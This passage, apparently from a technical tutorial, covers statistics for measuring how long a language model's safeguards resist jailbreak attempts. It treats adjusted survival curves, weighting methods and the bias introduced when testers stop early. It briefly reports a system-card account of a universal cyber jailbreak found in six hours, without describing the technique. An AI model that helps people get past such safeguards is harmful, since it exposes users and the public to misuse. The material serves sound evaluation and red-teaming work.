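The first part is the composition effect, which comes from the change in the mix and accounts for four fifths of the apparent improvement. The second part is the version effect.

The updated version's adjusted figure is 0.55, compared with 0.544 in the unadjusted analysis. The difference comes from the five requests that the testers stopped testing early, all of which were heavily defended. At strategy 8, 20 percent of the heavily defended requests still under test broke, but the unadjusted estimator in effect gives these five a 25 percent chance of breaking, which is the rate for both kinds of request together. Su's first assumption, that censoring is independent of T across all cases, therefore fails here, though the second can still hold.

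The split also depends on the order of the calculation. We could instead calculate how the updated version would have done against the requests that the old one faced, only a quarter of which were heavily defended. This gives 0.317, so the version effect is 0.017 and the composition effect is 0.233. Both splits are arithmetically correct, but they measure the version effect over different mixes of requests.

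Chernozhukov and colleagues stress that such a split isn't necessarily causal. The 0.05 is the difference that remains after adjusting for one recorded feature. If the testers of the updated version had also learned a new technique, the 0.05 would include the effect of that technique.

### The mix decides the answer

Each target mix gives a different estimate from the same test:

| Target mix | Share heavily defended | Old version | Updated version | Difference |
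|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests tested on the old version | 25% | 0.300 | 0.317 | 0.017 |
| All 80 requests | 50% | 0.400 | 0.433 | 0.033 |
| Requests tested on the updated version | 75% | 0.500 | 0.550 | 0.050 |
| Heavily defended requests only | 100% | 0.600 | 0.667 | 0.067 |

Denz and Timmesfeld use the medical names for the first three. The effect over all 80 requests is the average treatment effect, the effect over the requests sent to the updated version is the effect on the treated, and the effect over those sent to the old version is the effect on the untreated. The stratified method in their software uses the full sample by default, which in this example is an equal mix.

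These mixes may not resemble what attackers send, because testers choose requests for their own reasons. A developer can instead take the target mix from live traffic, since the X* in Su's formula can come from a different group of cases. If only 2 percent of the harmful requests in that traffic were heavily defended, the difference would be about 0.001, and the update would barely change the overall chance of a jailbreak.

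In this example, every mix gives a positive or zero effect, but that isn't guaranteed. Suppose one more of the lightly defended requests had broken on the updated version, so that 9 of the 10 broke and survival was 0.10. The difference would be −0.058 over the old version's requests, −0.017 over all 80 and +0.025 over the updated version's. Depending on the mix, a developer could truthfully announce that the update had delayed jailbreaks or hastened them. The team should therefore choose the mix before it sees the results. If it also publishes the curve for each kind of request, readers can compute the average for any other mix.

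### When a group runs out of cases

An adjusted curve can go only as far as its weakest group. The simple stratified average works, as Denz and Timmesfeld explain, only at times when at least one case is still at risk in every group. Suppose the testers had also stopped the four lightly defended requests that were still unbroken on the updated version after strategy 5. There would then be no estimate for lightly defended requests beyond that point, and the equal-mix curve would have to end there, although 20 heavily defended requests were still under test. The developer could report the comparison up to strategy 5, or continue it for heavily defended requests alone. The second choice changes the population, so it should appear under its own name. (Denz and Timmesfeld's software also includes a more elaborate stratified estimator that was designed to overcome this difficulty.)

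Groups run out of requests much sooner when the analyst adjusts for several covariates. With four request categories, three levels of attacker skill, two types of access and a record of whether the attacker already knew a working jailbreak, there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 48 groups. The test planned earlier, with 330 requests on each version, would average about seven requests per group on each version, and some groups would have none on one of the versions. The analyst can merge groups, which leaves some differences unadjusted, or use a regression model that pools data across groups, which requires assumptions about how the covariates affect the hazard.

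## Other ways to adjust the curves, and how to choose

When the covariates define 48 groups and some are empty, the analyst can't draw a separate curve for every group. The analyst can instead model which version each case faced, model how long cases last, or combine the two. These methods estimate the same counterfactual curves as the stratified average and Su's kernel-based estimator. They all require positivity and no unmeasured common causes, but they differ in which model must be correct and in what they assume about censoring.

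### Weighting by the chance of facing each version

Inverse-probability-of-treatment weighting counts a case more heavily if cases like it rarely faced that version. If π(z | x) is the probability that a case with covariates x faces version z, each case gets the weight

wᵢ = 1/π(zᵢ | xᵢ)

In the constructed test of 80 requests, testers tried 30 of the 40 heavily defended requests and 10 of the 40 lightly defended ones on the updated version. Each heavily defended request gets a weight of 40/30 = 1.33 and each lightly defended one gets 40/10 = 4, so the two kinds count equally, as 40 requests each. With more covariates, analysts usually estimate π with logistic regression.

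The curve for version z is the Kaplan-Meier product with total weights in place of counts:

S_z(t) = product of (1 − dᵢʷ/nᵢʷ) over every time tᵢ ≤ t at which a jailbreak occurred

At strategy 2, the requests that broke have a total weight of 30.7 out of 80, so the updated version's curve falls to 0.617, the same as the stratified average. At strategy 8, the requests that broke have a weight of 13.3 out of 42.7, and the curve falls to 0.424, below the stratified average of 0.433.

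The five requests that the testers stopped early are again the reason, because the weights correct for which requests faced the version but not for which ones left the test. Denz and Timmesfeld point out that this estimator doesn't support censoring that depends on the covariates, so an analyst would need further weights for the censoring.

### Predicting with a regression model

Outcome regression is standardisation with a model's predictions in place of separate curves. The analyst fits a model of T, uses it to predict survival under version z for every case in the target mix, and averages the predictions:

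S_z(t) = (1/n) × (sum of m_z(t, Xᵢ) over the n target cases)

The usual choice is a Cox model:

m_z(t, x) = S₀(t)^exp(γz + βx)

Here z is 0 for the old version and 1 for the updated one, and S₀(t) is the curve for a reference case on the old version. Because the model pools data across groups, it can predict a curve for a group with very few cases.

The model has to be right, though. In this one, the update multiplies the hazard by the same factor, exp(γ), for every kind of request. In the constructed test the update helped only with heavily defended requests, so the model would wrongly show some benefit for the others too. Letting γ differ by category, or fitting a separate model to each version, avoids this. Denz and colleagues add that a Cox model should include every important predictor of T, even those unrelated to which version a case faced. Leaving one out can break the proportional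 hazards assumption, as in the earlier example that mixed easy and hard requests.

Censoring may depend on any covariate in the model. (Denz and Timmesfeld suggest regression for this situation, although the overview table of their software marks it as not supporting dependent censoring.)

### Combining the two

A doubly robust estimator starts from the regression's predictions and corrects them with weighted prediction errors. Westling, Gilbert and colleagues (2021), in *Inference for treatment-specific survival curves using machine learning*, give a version that covers both continuous time and counts of attempts. For counts it is

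S_z(t) = (1/n) × (sum of S(t | z, Xᵢ) × (1 − Rᵢ) over all n cases)

For a case that faced the other version, Rᵢ is 0. For a case that faced version z,

Rᵢ = 1/π(z | Xᵢ) × (sum of (Bᵢ(u) − h(u | z, Xᵢ)) / (S(u | z, Xᵢ) × G(u | z, Xᵢ)))

The sum runs over the times u ≤ t at which the case was still unbroken and under test. Bᵢ(u) is 1 if the case broke at u and 0 otherwise, h is the predicted hazard, and G is the predicted chance that testing had not stopped before u. If cases break more often than the model predicted, R is positive on average, which lowers the curve.

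The constructed test shows why one correct model is enough. Suppose the regression ignores category and gives every request on the updated version an 11/40 chance of breaking at strategy 2. The average predicted survival is then 0.725. With the correct weights of 1.33 and 4, the observed breaks exceed the predicted ones by 8.7 out of 80, or 0.108, and subtracting this gives the right answer of 0.617. Suppose instead that the regression is right but the weights are wrong, say 2 for every request. The prediction errors cancel within each category, so the correction is zero and the estimate is again 0.617. If both are wrong in these ways, the estimate stays at 0.725.

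Censoring weakens the doubly robust guarantee. Westling and colleagues show that their estimator is consistent if the model of T is right, or if the models of version and censoring are both right. The doubly robust method in Denz and Timmesfeld's software assumes by default that censoring is completely random. A red team that stopped earlier on some categories should replace that default with a censoring model, such as a Cox model in which stopping is the event.

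### How the methods compare in simulation

Denz and colleagues simulated a million people with a known survival time under each of two treatments. They then drew samples of 100 to 1,000 people, kept one of the two times for each person, and censored about 23 percent at random. They ran each setting 2,000 times under five scenarios: outcome and treatment models both right, only the outcome model right, only the treatment model right, both wrong, and each wrong about a different covariate. A wrong model misstated the shape of a covariate's effect.

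| Method | Bias | Variation around the true curve |
|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted Kaplan-Meier | In every scenario | Not the main problem |
| Cox regression, averaged | If the outcome model is wrong, and below 300 cases even if it is right | Lowest |
| Inverse-probability weighting | If the treatment model is wrong | Moderate |
| Matching cases with similar π | If the treatment model is wrong | Highest |
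| Cox regression fitted to weighted cases | If the outcome model is wrong, despite the weights | Not singled out |
| Empirical likelihood, which forces covariate averages to match | Small, if the treatment covariates are wrong | Similar to weighting |
| Doubly robust | Only if both models are wrong about the same thing | Similar to weighting, or slightly better |

The doubly robust method stayed unbiased when each model was wrong about a different covariate, and in small samples too. But an overall bias of zero can be misleading, because when the outcome model was wrong, the averaged Cox curves were too high at some times and too low at others, and the errors cancelled.

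The researchers also tried versions based on pseudo-values, which replace each case with its contribution to the Kaplan-Meier curve:

n × S(t) − (n − 1) × S⁻ⁱ(t)

S⁻ⁱ is the curve without case i. In the first example of six requests, the request abandoned after attempt 3 has, at attempt 4, a pseudo-value of 6 × 0.417 − 5 × 0.40 = 0.5, so it counts as half broken. A request that lasted to attempt 6 has a pseudo-value of 1.17 at the same point. Ordinary regression or weighting can then proceed as if nothing had been censored, and these versions performed similarly to the standard ones.

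A practical drawback of the doubly robust formula is that its estimates can fall outside the range from 0 to 1 or rise over time. With 100 cases, 81 percent of the treated group's doubly robust curves rose somewhere, and 20 percent left the range. With 1,000 cases, 23 percent rose and 2 percent left the range, though 64 percent of the control group's curves still rose somewhere.

To repair a curve, analysts cut off values outside the range of 0 to 1, then apply isotonic regression, which finds the closest curve that never rises. If the estimates at two neighbouring attempts are 0.80 and 0.82, both become 0.81. These corrections improved the fit in 86 percent of cases, usually by very little.

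Denz and colleagues recommend doubly robust methods, and their results support that. But they simulated survival times from a Cox model, which favors the Cox-based methods, and their censoring was random. Their simulation therefore doesn't show how well any of the methods would work when testers give up on requests that look hopeless.

The team's *adjustedCurves* package, for the statistical language R, provides every method in the table except the regression on weighted cases through one function. It also offers three forms of stratification and a few methods that adjust for unmeasured common causes but require special extra variables. It computes confidence intervals, some by repeated resampling, and can apply the two repairs. It doesn't handle interval-censored times, so analyzing breaks that fell between monthly tests requires other software.

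### What machine learning adds

Logistic and Cox models are often too simple for requests whose difficulty depends on wording, topic and attacker together. Flexible models such as random forests can capture more of this, but they also fit noise. Westling and colleagues therefore use cross-fitting. They split the cases into, say, five parts, train the models on four, and apply them to the fifth, rotating until every case has predictions from models that never saw it. (If the data include four wordings of one behaviour, all four should go in the same part.)

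The doubly robust form matters here because its bias depends on the product of the errors in its two halves. If each is off by 10 percent, the resulting bias is around 1 percent. Models whose errors shrink slowly can therefore still support ordinary confidence intervals, provided that the product shrinks fast enough as data accumulate. To avoid relying on one model, the researchers weight several candidates by how well they predict held-out cases. *SurvHTE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of machine-learning methods for survival data, supports this caution. In one scenario, one family of methods most often had the least bias in average effects, while in another, three families tied.

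Small samples remain a problem. *Simple Covariate Adjustment for Many Estimands Using Stable Balancing Weights* (2026) compared several methods in simulations, and Westling and colleagues' software had the largest bias at the smallest sample size. The bias was usually small, at most about 1.5 percent of the true value. But in one setting a single extreme estimate raised the average bias to 0.34, and the software didn't flag that estimate as a failure.

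### When the weights are extreme

Inverting a small probability magnifies any error in it. If 2 percent of novice attackers faced the updated version but the model estimates 1 percent, each novice who faced it gets a weight of 100 instead of 50. Capping the weights is common, but Pham, Hirshberg and colleagues warn in *A Stable and Efficient Covariate-Balancing Estimator for Causal Survival Effects* (2024) that it often causes serious bias.

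Their alternative never inverts a probability. It searches directly for weights that make the cases still under test at each time resemble the target mix, minimising

imbalance² + (σ²/n) × (sum of squared weights)

The second term penalises large weights, and σ sets the strength of the penalty. With 200 cases per dataset, the standard doubly robust estimator's errors jumped at some time points, while the balancing estimator's did not. Causal survival forests, a method based on many decision trees, had even smaller errors, though their confidence intervals were slightly less reliable on the synthetic data.

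Another option is to change the population the estimate describes. With two versions, overlap weights count each case by its chance of facing the *other* version, so cases that could easily have faced either count most. *Propensity score weighted Cox regression for survival outcomes in observational studies* (2026) compares them with inverse-probability weights. As overlap weakened, the bias of inverse weighting grew from under 6 percent to about 30 percent for one of the effects, and its confidence intervals contained the true value only 60 to 70 percent of the time. The bias of overlap weighting stayed within 6 percent throughout. But its result applies to a narrower mix of cases, which may include few of the novices a developer is worried about.

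### Differences anywhere in the distribution

A comparison at one time could miss the effect of an update that delays early jailbreaks but hastens later ones. *Causal survival embeddings* (García-Meixide and Matabuena, 2023) represents the whole distribution of event times as one smooth function, by averaging a small bump centred on each time. With a suitable bump, two of these functions are the same only if the distributions are the same. The paper provides a basis for testing whether two distributions differ, but doesn't supply a test.

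It also assumes that, within each version, censoring is independent of T without conditioning on the covariates. Setting different attempt limits for different categories can violate this assumption. *Semiparametric Efficient Test for Interpretable Distributional Treatment Effects* (2026) does provide a test built on similar functions, but for uncensored outcomes.

The test that Westling and colleagues propose suits jailbreak data better because it allows censoring to depend on recorded covariates. It adds up the absolute gap between the two adjusted curves over time, so early gains and later losses can't cancel out. A developer that trains many copies with different amounts of refusal training could use a related test from *A class of nonparametric methods for evaluating the effect of continuous treatments* (Jin, Gilbert and Hudson, 2024). This test checks whether survival at a chosen time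 is the same for every amount, without grouping the amounts into arbitrary bands.

### Choosing a method

| Data | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|
| A few categories, with enough cases of each kind on both versions | Stratified average |
| Several covariates and a few hundred cases | Doubly robust, with Cox and logistic models |
| Many or continuous covariates and thousands of cases | Doubly robust, with machine learning and cross-fitting |
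| Some kinds of case rarely faced one version | Balancing or overlap weights |
| Some kinds of case never faced one version | A narrower population, or more testing |

The boundaries are rough, and they assume enough jailbreaks. A thousand requests with only 30 jailbreaks won't support a model with 20 covariates.

Before trusting any adjusted curve, the analyst should count the cases of each kind on each version and look at the largest weights. *Living forwards or understanding backwards* (2026) uses the extreme upper tail of the weights as one warning sign and the effective sample size as another. The usual formula for the latter is

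(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

In the constructed test, the 40 requests on the updated version have an effective size of 30. If 39 of them had been heavily defended and one lightly defended, while the old version had 39 lightly defended and one heavily defended, the one lightly defended request on the updated version would have a weight of 40 and the effective size would be 3.9. Doubly robust methods have this problem too. The simulations in *Demystify Doubly-Robust Estimation* (2026) ran 10,000 times per setting, but under poor overlap the untrimmed doubly robust results still changed noticeably with the random seed.

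Running two or three methods is a check that takes little extra work. When the weighted curve gave 0.424 and the stratified one 0.433, the disagreement pointed to the early stopping. Agreement between methods is less informative. Denz and Timmesfeld illustrate their software with data on 2,982 breast cancer patients. Before adjustment, hormonal therapy looks harmful because doctors gave it to patients with a worse prognosis. After adjustment for five recorded features, weighting, regression and the doubly robust method all show almost no difference, yet randomised trials have found that the therapy reduces deaths. The data may simply be too imprecise to show a small benefit, but if doctors also acted on something unrecorded, all three methods would share the error.

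No adjustment method can make up for comparisons missing from the data. Features of the version itself, such as its release date or the filter around it, have no overlap because every case on a version has the same value. With four versions, a regression can fit both a trend over release dates and an effect of refusal training, but the estimated effect depends on the assumed shape of the trend.

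## When unbroken cases bias the comparison

Every adjusted curve so far rests on the assumption that cases that left the test would have broken at the same rate as comparable cases that stayed. But an update can change which requests testers give up on, so the assumption may hold for the old version and fail for the new one. The estimated effect can then have the wrong sign.

### How stopping can be related to breaking

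In the simplest case, the censoring time C is independent of T, as when every request gets ten attempts. Lillelund, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call this random censoring and distinguish it from censoring that is independent of T only among cases with the same covariates. In their example, tumour grade affects both how long cancer patients live and how likely they are to drop out of contact, but among patients with the same grade, dropping out is unrelated to survival.

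The adjusted curves require conditionally independent censoring, which means that among cases with the same covariates and version, the time at which observation stopped carries no information about when a jailbreak would have come. If the two times are still related within these groups, the censoring is dependent, usually because testers reacted to something the analysis leaves out.

The earlier example of longer limits for biological requests met the conditional assumption but not the overall one. The reverse, which *Counterfactual Inference in Duration Models with Random Censoring* also allows for, takes a coincidence. In a constructed example, 50 heavily defended and 50 lightly defended requests are unbroken at hour 5, and half of each kind would break by hour 10. The testers then stop 50 of the 100:

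| | Would break, stopped | Would hold out, stopped | Estimated share unbroken at hour 10 | True share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily defended | 5 of 25 | 20 of 25 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Lightly defended | 20 of 25 | 5 of 25 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| All requests | 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Over all 100 requests, stopping is unrelated to breaking, so a single Kaplan-Meier curve is correct. But the separate curves for the two kinds are both badly wrong, and standardising them to a mix that is three quarters heavily defended gives 0.35. Here the adjustment creates a bias that the unadjusted curve didn't have.

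The Kaplan-Meier estimator requires a weaker condition than independence. Overgaard and Hansen (2019), in *On the assumption of independent right censoring*, prove that the estimator converges to the true curve exactly when the hazard among cases still under observation equals the hazard among all unbroken cases. Suppose testers drop the hopeless requests at hour 5 and an equal share of the promising ones at hour 6. During the hour between, the requests still under test don't represent the ones that left, but this doesn't bias the curve if no request would break in that hour. A team can't count on that, so it should ask whether the remaining cases represent those that left.

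The general name for data that are incomplete in a harmless way is coarsening at random. Roughly, the chance that some part of the truth is hidden must depend only on what the analyst can still see. An update study hides things twice, because each case faces only one version and the testing of that version may then stop early. Baer, Ertefaie and Strawderman (2025), in *On Causal Inference for the Survivor Function*, found that earlier papers on counterfactual survival curves had stated conditions that don't amount to coarsening at random, although several of the papers asserted that they did. Baer and colleagues work out the exact conditions and base their own results on a sequential form:

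(T(0), T(1)) is independent of the version faced, given X

T(z) is independent of C(z), given X and version z, at stopping times before the break

C(z) is the time when observation would stop under version z. It is defined separately for each version because testers may quit sooner on a model that refuses more. The phrase "before the break" makes the condition weaker than full independence, since once a request has broken, it doesn't matter when testers would have stopped.

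Full coarsening at random also requires that stopping on one version carry no information about the time to a jailbreak on the other. A tester could violate this by dropping a request on the new version after remembering how it went on the old one. But Baer and colleagues point out that neither the full nor the sequential form is strictly necessary for estimating the curves. The sequential form is sufficient if positivity also holds, which here means that every kind of case has a real chance of being tested on each version and of still being under test at the last time on the curve.

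### Why observation ended

The reason for stopping often shows which of these situations a team is in.

| Reason | Classification | Likely error if the analyst treats it as random censoring |
|---|---|---|
| The attempt budget ran out | Harmless censoring | None, up to the limit |
| The release is recent | Harmless if early and late tests are alike | None, but the curve ends early |
| Testers gave up on a hopeless request | Missing data | Curve too low |
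| The developer patched the version after a near miss | Missing data about the unpatched version | Curve too high |
| The developer retired the version | Competing event, or missing data about how long it would have lasted | Depends on the reason for retirement |
| An attacker kept a jailbreak secret | A break that the data miss | Curve too high |

*Escaping Alignment* (2026), a study of repeated sampling, used about 10,000 attempts per prompt. That was enough to jailbreak most prompts, and the rest were censored. The curve ends at that limit, and extending it with a standard formula would be risky because the study also found that success rates don't follow the fixed power law reported in earlier work.

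Talokar and colleagues record T = ∞ for an intent that no strategy broke within the limit. This is safe with a fixed budget, where every intent gets the same number of strategies. But if a team also recorded T = ∞ for an intent it had abandoned after three strategies, that intent would count as having survived all ten.

Short follow-up is harmless when it only reflects a recent release date. It becomes a problem if the team tests easy requests in the first week and hard ones in the last, because the hard requests then have the shortest follow-up. Recording the request category is usually enough to correct for this.

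Retirement is different, because the public can no longer jailbreak a closed model once the developer has withdrawn it. *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings* (Young, Stensrud and colleagues, 2018) defines a competing event as one that makes the event of interest impossible. For example, a man with prostate cancer who dies of heart disease cannot die of the cancer. Training material from ICH, which sets international standards for drug trials, treats terminal events such as death as part of the trial's research question, and withdrawal from the study or loss of contact as missing data. By that standard, a request that testers abandon is missing data, because someone could still have broken it.

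With competing events, Young and colleagues distinguish the total effect, which leaves those events in place, from the direct effect, which describes a world where nothing prevents the event of interest. The two can differ widely when accounts are banned. OpenAI, for example, may suspend or ban accounts that its monitoring flags for cyber misuse. In a constructed example, an attacker has a 10 percent chance per week of a first jailbreak on either version, but the update also brings a system that bans 30 percent of the remaining attackers at the start of each week. After four weeks, 34 percent of attackers have broken the old version and 16 percent the updated one. The total effect is therefore an 18-point drop in the share of attackers who succeed, while the direct effect is zero because the model refuses no better than before.

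A developer interested in public protection wants the total effect, and one evaluating refusal training wants the direct effect. Treating banned attackers as censored gives the direct effect, provided that the bans don't fall mainly on the attackers who were closest to succeeding. (If a banned attacker can simply open a new account, the ban is a delay and not a competing event.)

Patches raise another difficulty because they change the thing under test. In *On treating right-censoring events like treatments*, Wen, Sarvet and Young (2025) distinguish two survival curves that analysts often confuse. One shows survival if the events that end observation never happened, and the other shows survival if they happen as they normally do. The curves coincide if these events have no effect on the outcome. When Wen and colleagues simulated an event that lowered survival, the curves diverged, and the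 gap was larger with about 56 percent of cases censored than with 28 percent.

In samples of 1,000, a standard estimator of the first curve averaged 0.393 at the last time point, against a true value of 0.392, but an analyst who wanted the second curve could not have used that estimate. For a safety update, the first curve shows how long a version would last if nobody patched it, and the second shows how long it lasts as the developer maintains it. To estimate the second, testers have to keep going after each patch without resetting the clock. If they stop at the patch, they can estimate only the first, and they have to account for developers' tendency to patch when a jailbreak is close.

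A secret jailbreak is recorded as an unbroken case, but it isn't censored, because the break came before observation ended. This could make an update look more effective than it is, because a rarer jailbreak is more valuable to keep private. In a hypothetical example, 40 of 100 cases break on each version, and attackers disclose 36 of the jailbreaks on the old version but only 20 on the new one. The survival curves would end at 0.64 and 0.80, although both should end at 0.60. Censoring weights can't correct this, because the data don't show which cases recorded as unbroken were actually broken.

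### GPT-5.5 and a version with no follow-up

A patch can also leave the new version with no usable data. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute tested the model's safeguards against cyber misuse before the April launch. In six hours of expert work, the Institute developed a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in longer tasks where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the Institute couldn't verify that the final configuration worked because the copy OpenAI provided had a configuration problem.

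T is six hours for the version that the Institute broke. The final configuration has no valid time under test, so it is effectively censored at zero. It is never counted as at risk and does not affect the survival curve. Recording it as unbroken would treat the lack of a valid test as evidence of safety, and assigning it six hours would ignore the updates.

The data are missing because of a configuration problem, which probably had nothing to do with how hard the final safeguards were to break. But the tests violate the positivity assumption, because they had no chance of observing the final configuration after time zero.

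OpenAI also ran separate campaigns with outside red-teamers and reports that the final configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak they found. Like a replay of old attacks, this result doesn't show how long an expert would need to find a new jailbreak. That time is the T needed for a comparison with the six hours.

### When the estimated effect changes sign

Giving up on hopeless requests can do more than shrink the estimated effect. In a constructed example, testers try 100 requests on each version. On the old version, 30 break by hour 5 and another 20 by hour 10. The testers follow every request to the end, so S(10) is 0.50.

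On the updated version, 20 break by hour 5. Forty of the remaining 80 look hopeless, and the testers stop working on them. Of the other 40, 20 break by hour 10. The Kaplan-Meier estimate is

S(10) = (1 − 20/100) × (1 − 20/40) = 0.40

But none of the 40 hopeless requests would have broken by hour 10, so the true value is 0.60. The update raised the share of unbroken requests by 10 percentage points, but the study shows a 10-point drop.

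A larger test would only make the wrong answer look more certain. With 1,000 requests on each version in the same proportions, the 95 percent interval for the difference would run from −0.15 to −0.05, so a useful update would appear to have done statistically significant harm.

Dropping hopeless requests on both versions wouldn't solve the problem either, because the better version has more of them and so the errors don't cancel. Suppose only 20 requests looked hopeless on the old version at hour 5, and none of them would have broken by hour 10. Dropping them would give 0.70 × (1 − 20/50) = 0.42 for the old version, still above the 0.40 for the new one.

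The opposite happens if near-misses leave the test. Suppose the developer sees at hour 5 that attacks on 40 of the same 80 requests are close to working, and patches the updated version against them. Those 40 requests leave the test of the unpatched version, although 20 of them would have broken by hour 10. The remaining 40 have no chance of breaking, so the curve stays at 0.80. The update then appears to add 30 points over the old version, three times its real effect.

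### Weighting the cases that stayed

Inverse-probability-of-censoring weighting corrects this kind of bias by giving more weight to requests that stay under test and are similar to those no longer tested. The biostatisticians James Robins and Dianne Finkelstein used it in 2000 to correct for dependent censoring in an AIDS trial. The method works only if testing continues on some of the hopeless requests.

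Suppose that the testers stop 30 of the 40 hopeless requests, chosen at random, and continue with 10. The ordinary estimate improves, but it is still too low:

S(10) = 0.80 × (1 − 20/50) = 0.48

Each of the 10 had a one-in-four chance of continuing, so each gets a weight of 4. The promising requests were certain to continue and keep a weight of 1:

S(10) = 0.80 × (1 − 20/(40 + 10 × 4)) = 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60

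This is the correct value. The calculation resembles the random continuation that a team can plan in advance, except that most teams won't have drawn lots and will have to estimate the probabilities from the log. *Is inverse probability of censoring weighting a safer choice than per-protocol analysis* describes the steps for clinical trials. The analyst first fits a logistic regression for the chance that a case still under observation leaves at each visit, using both its starting features and what has happened to it since. The weight at visit t is then the product

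wᵢ(t) = 1/(1 − pᵢ(1)) × 1/(1 − pᵢ(2)) × … × 1/(1 − pᵢ(t))

where pᵢ(k) is the predicted chance that case i leaves at visit k. For a red team, the visits could be hourly reviews of each request. A request that had an even chance of being dropped at each of two reviews, and stayed both times, has a weight of 2 × 2 = 4. Analysts often use stabilised weights, which put a second probability of staying in the numerator instead of 1 and are usually less variable.

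The censoring model can include refusals and partial successes during the test, although the comparison itself shouldn't adjust for refusals. Both help identify the continuing requests that most resemble the ones that dropped out. Features recorded at the start may not be enough for this. *Doubly robust estimator of risk in the presence of censoring* raises this doubt about a Japanese trial of a cholesterol drug, in which about 10 percent of patients left early. Likewise, testers judge a request "hopeless" only after seeing how the model replies.

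Weights that ignore those features don't help. Lillelund and colleagues warn that a single censoring curve for all cases can leave the estimate biased when censoring depends on covariates. In the example, 50 of the 80 requests continue, so a single curve would give every request a weight of 80/50 = 1.6. The estimate is then 0.80 × (1 − 32/80) = 0.48, the same as without weighting.

If the versions also faced different mixes of requests, each case needs both corrections. Baer and colleagues show that the weight is then

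1/(chance of facing that version × chance of still being under test)

If a request could both break and reach its stopping point on the same attempt, the analyst counts it as broken. The analyst therefore excludes requests that broke on that attempt from the group that could have been stopped when estimating the chance of stopping.

Like any adjustment for recorded features, weighting can't correct for what the log leaves out. If the testers chose the 10 continuing requests on an unrecorded hunch that they might still break, those 10 don't represent the other 30, and the weight of 4 magnifies the error.

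If the testers stop all 40 hopeless requests, the chance of continuing is zero and positivity fails. The weight is undefined, because it would require dividing by zero, and there is no request left to apply it to. If the testers continue with one of the 40, positivity barely holds. That request gets a weight of 40, so the estimate depends on its outcome. If one of the 40 would have broken by hour 10, the true value would be 0.59, but the estimate would be 0.20 if the testers happened to keep that request and 0.60 if they kept any other.

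Capping the weight brings back the bias, as it can with treatment weights. With a cap of 10 and no break, the example gives 0.80 × (1 − 20/50) = 0.48. *Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations on IPTW‐Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models* explains that the bias arises because cases with large weights often come from rare but informative groups.

### What to check before trusting the curves

The quickest check for bias is to draw a censoring curve for each version. This is a Kaplan-Meier curve that treats stopping as the event and a jailbreak as the end of observation. In the example where testers give up on all 40 hopeless requests, the updated version's curve falls to 0.50 at hour 5, while the old version's stays at 1 until the test ends at hour 10. Such a difference doesn't prove bias, because the budgets may have differed for good reasons. Bias is also possible when the curves are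 similar, since testers could drop hopeless requests on one version and near-misses on the other.

The analyst should therefore also count the reasons for stopping on each version. Forty entries of "looked hopeless" on the updated version and none on the old one would reveal the problem. *A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* suggests also checking what predicts leaving the study and whether the same things predict the event. In its example, patients whose treatment isn't working well are more likely both to move to another hospital and to stop the treatment. For requests, the analyst could check whether the number of flat refusals in the first five hours predicts both abandonment and, among requests that continued, a later break. If so, the refusal count belongs in the censoring model.

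This check and the weights both need those features for the requests that testers dropped. *Using Propensity Scores for Causal Inference* notes that this information is often unavailable. A red team can get it more easily than a hospital can, because it has the transcripts up to the moment it stopped.

The numbers at risk belong under every published curve. In the example with all 40 hopeless requests dropped, 70 requests are still under test on the old version just after hour 5 and only 40 on the updated one, even though more requests had broken on the old version. A reader who sees those numbers will notice that 40 requests are missing from the updated version.

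Weights grow as cases leave, so the analyst should also report the largest weight and the effective sample size at several times. When 10 of the 50 requests still under test after hour 5 are hopeless and have a weight of 4, the 50 carry about as much information as 32 equally weighted requests.

Any report of these numbers should also state the assumption behind them. In a review of 92 papers on survival methods and applications, Lillelund and colleagues found that about 72 percent used performance measures that didn't match the papers' aims, often without saying what they assumed about censoring. They also note that the observed data generally can't identify how T and C are related. If testers stop work on all 40 hopeless requests, the log is the same whether none or all of them would have broken by hour 10. The true S(10) could then be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.60, and only further testing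 or outside knowledge about those requests can narrow the range.

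## What can be concluded when the bias cannot be corrected

When weighting can't correct the bias, we can't tell from the log how large the bias is either, because the log contains only the earlier of the two times, T and C. Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, considered the same problem for animals exposed to several causes of death, each with its own potential time of death, when the experimenter sees only the earliest. Tsiatis proved that any data of this kind, even from an unlimited number of cases, fit a model in which the times are independent.

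In the constructed example with 100 requests on the updated version, 20 broke by hour 5, the testers then stopped work on 40, and 20 of the remaining 40 broke by hour 10. The testers may have dropped 40 requests that would all have stayed unbroken through hour 10, in which case the true S(10) is 0.60. Or they may have picked 40 at random from the 80 still unbroken, half of which would have broken by hour 10, in which case it is 0.40. Both explanations would produce the same log, so no test on the log can distinguish them. Some model in which stopping is independent of when a request would have broken always fits the log, so a good fit is not evidence of independence.

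Wrongly assuming independence can cause a large error. In an example from the same paper, true survival at time 5 is 61 percent. An estimate that assumes independence, calculated without mistakes, is 47 percent when the event and censoring times are weakly related and 17 percent when they are more strongly related.

### The range that needs no assumption about stopping

Because 40 requests broke and 20 lasted to hour 10, the log still limits S(10) to between 0.20 and 0.60. The statistician Arthur Peterson published the general form of these bounds in 1976:

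share seen unbroken at t ≤ S(t) ≤ 1 − share seen to break by t

On the old version, the testers followed every request and S(10) was 0.50. The effect of the update at hour 10 therefore lies between −0.30 and +0.10, before allowing for sampling error. A developer can't tell from this whether the update helped.

The width of the range equals the share of requests that testers stopped early. If they stopped some on both versions, the two widths add up. For example, if testers had also stopped 20 of the old version's requests at hour 5, its S(10) would lie between 0.30 and 0.50, and the effect would lie between −0.30 and +0.30.

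At hour 5, however, no data are missing yet. Survival was 0.80 on the updated version and 0.70 on the old one, so the developer can report a gain of 10 percentage points over the first five hours without assuming anything about the 40 dropped requests.

For adjusted curves, the analyst computes the bounds for each kind of request and averages them over the target mix. In the constructed test of 40 requests on each version, testers stopped work early on only five requests, all heavily defended. With an equal mix, the estimated effect is +0.033 and the bounds run from −0.033 to +0.050. Because the estimated effect is so small, the five unfinished requests are enough to leave the sign of the effect undetermined.

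### How many of the stopped requests would have to break

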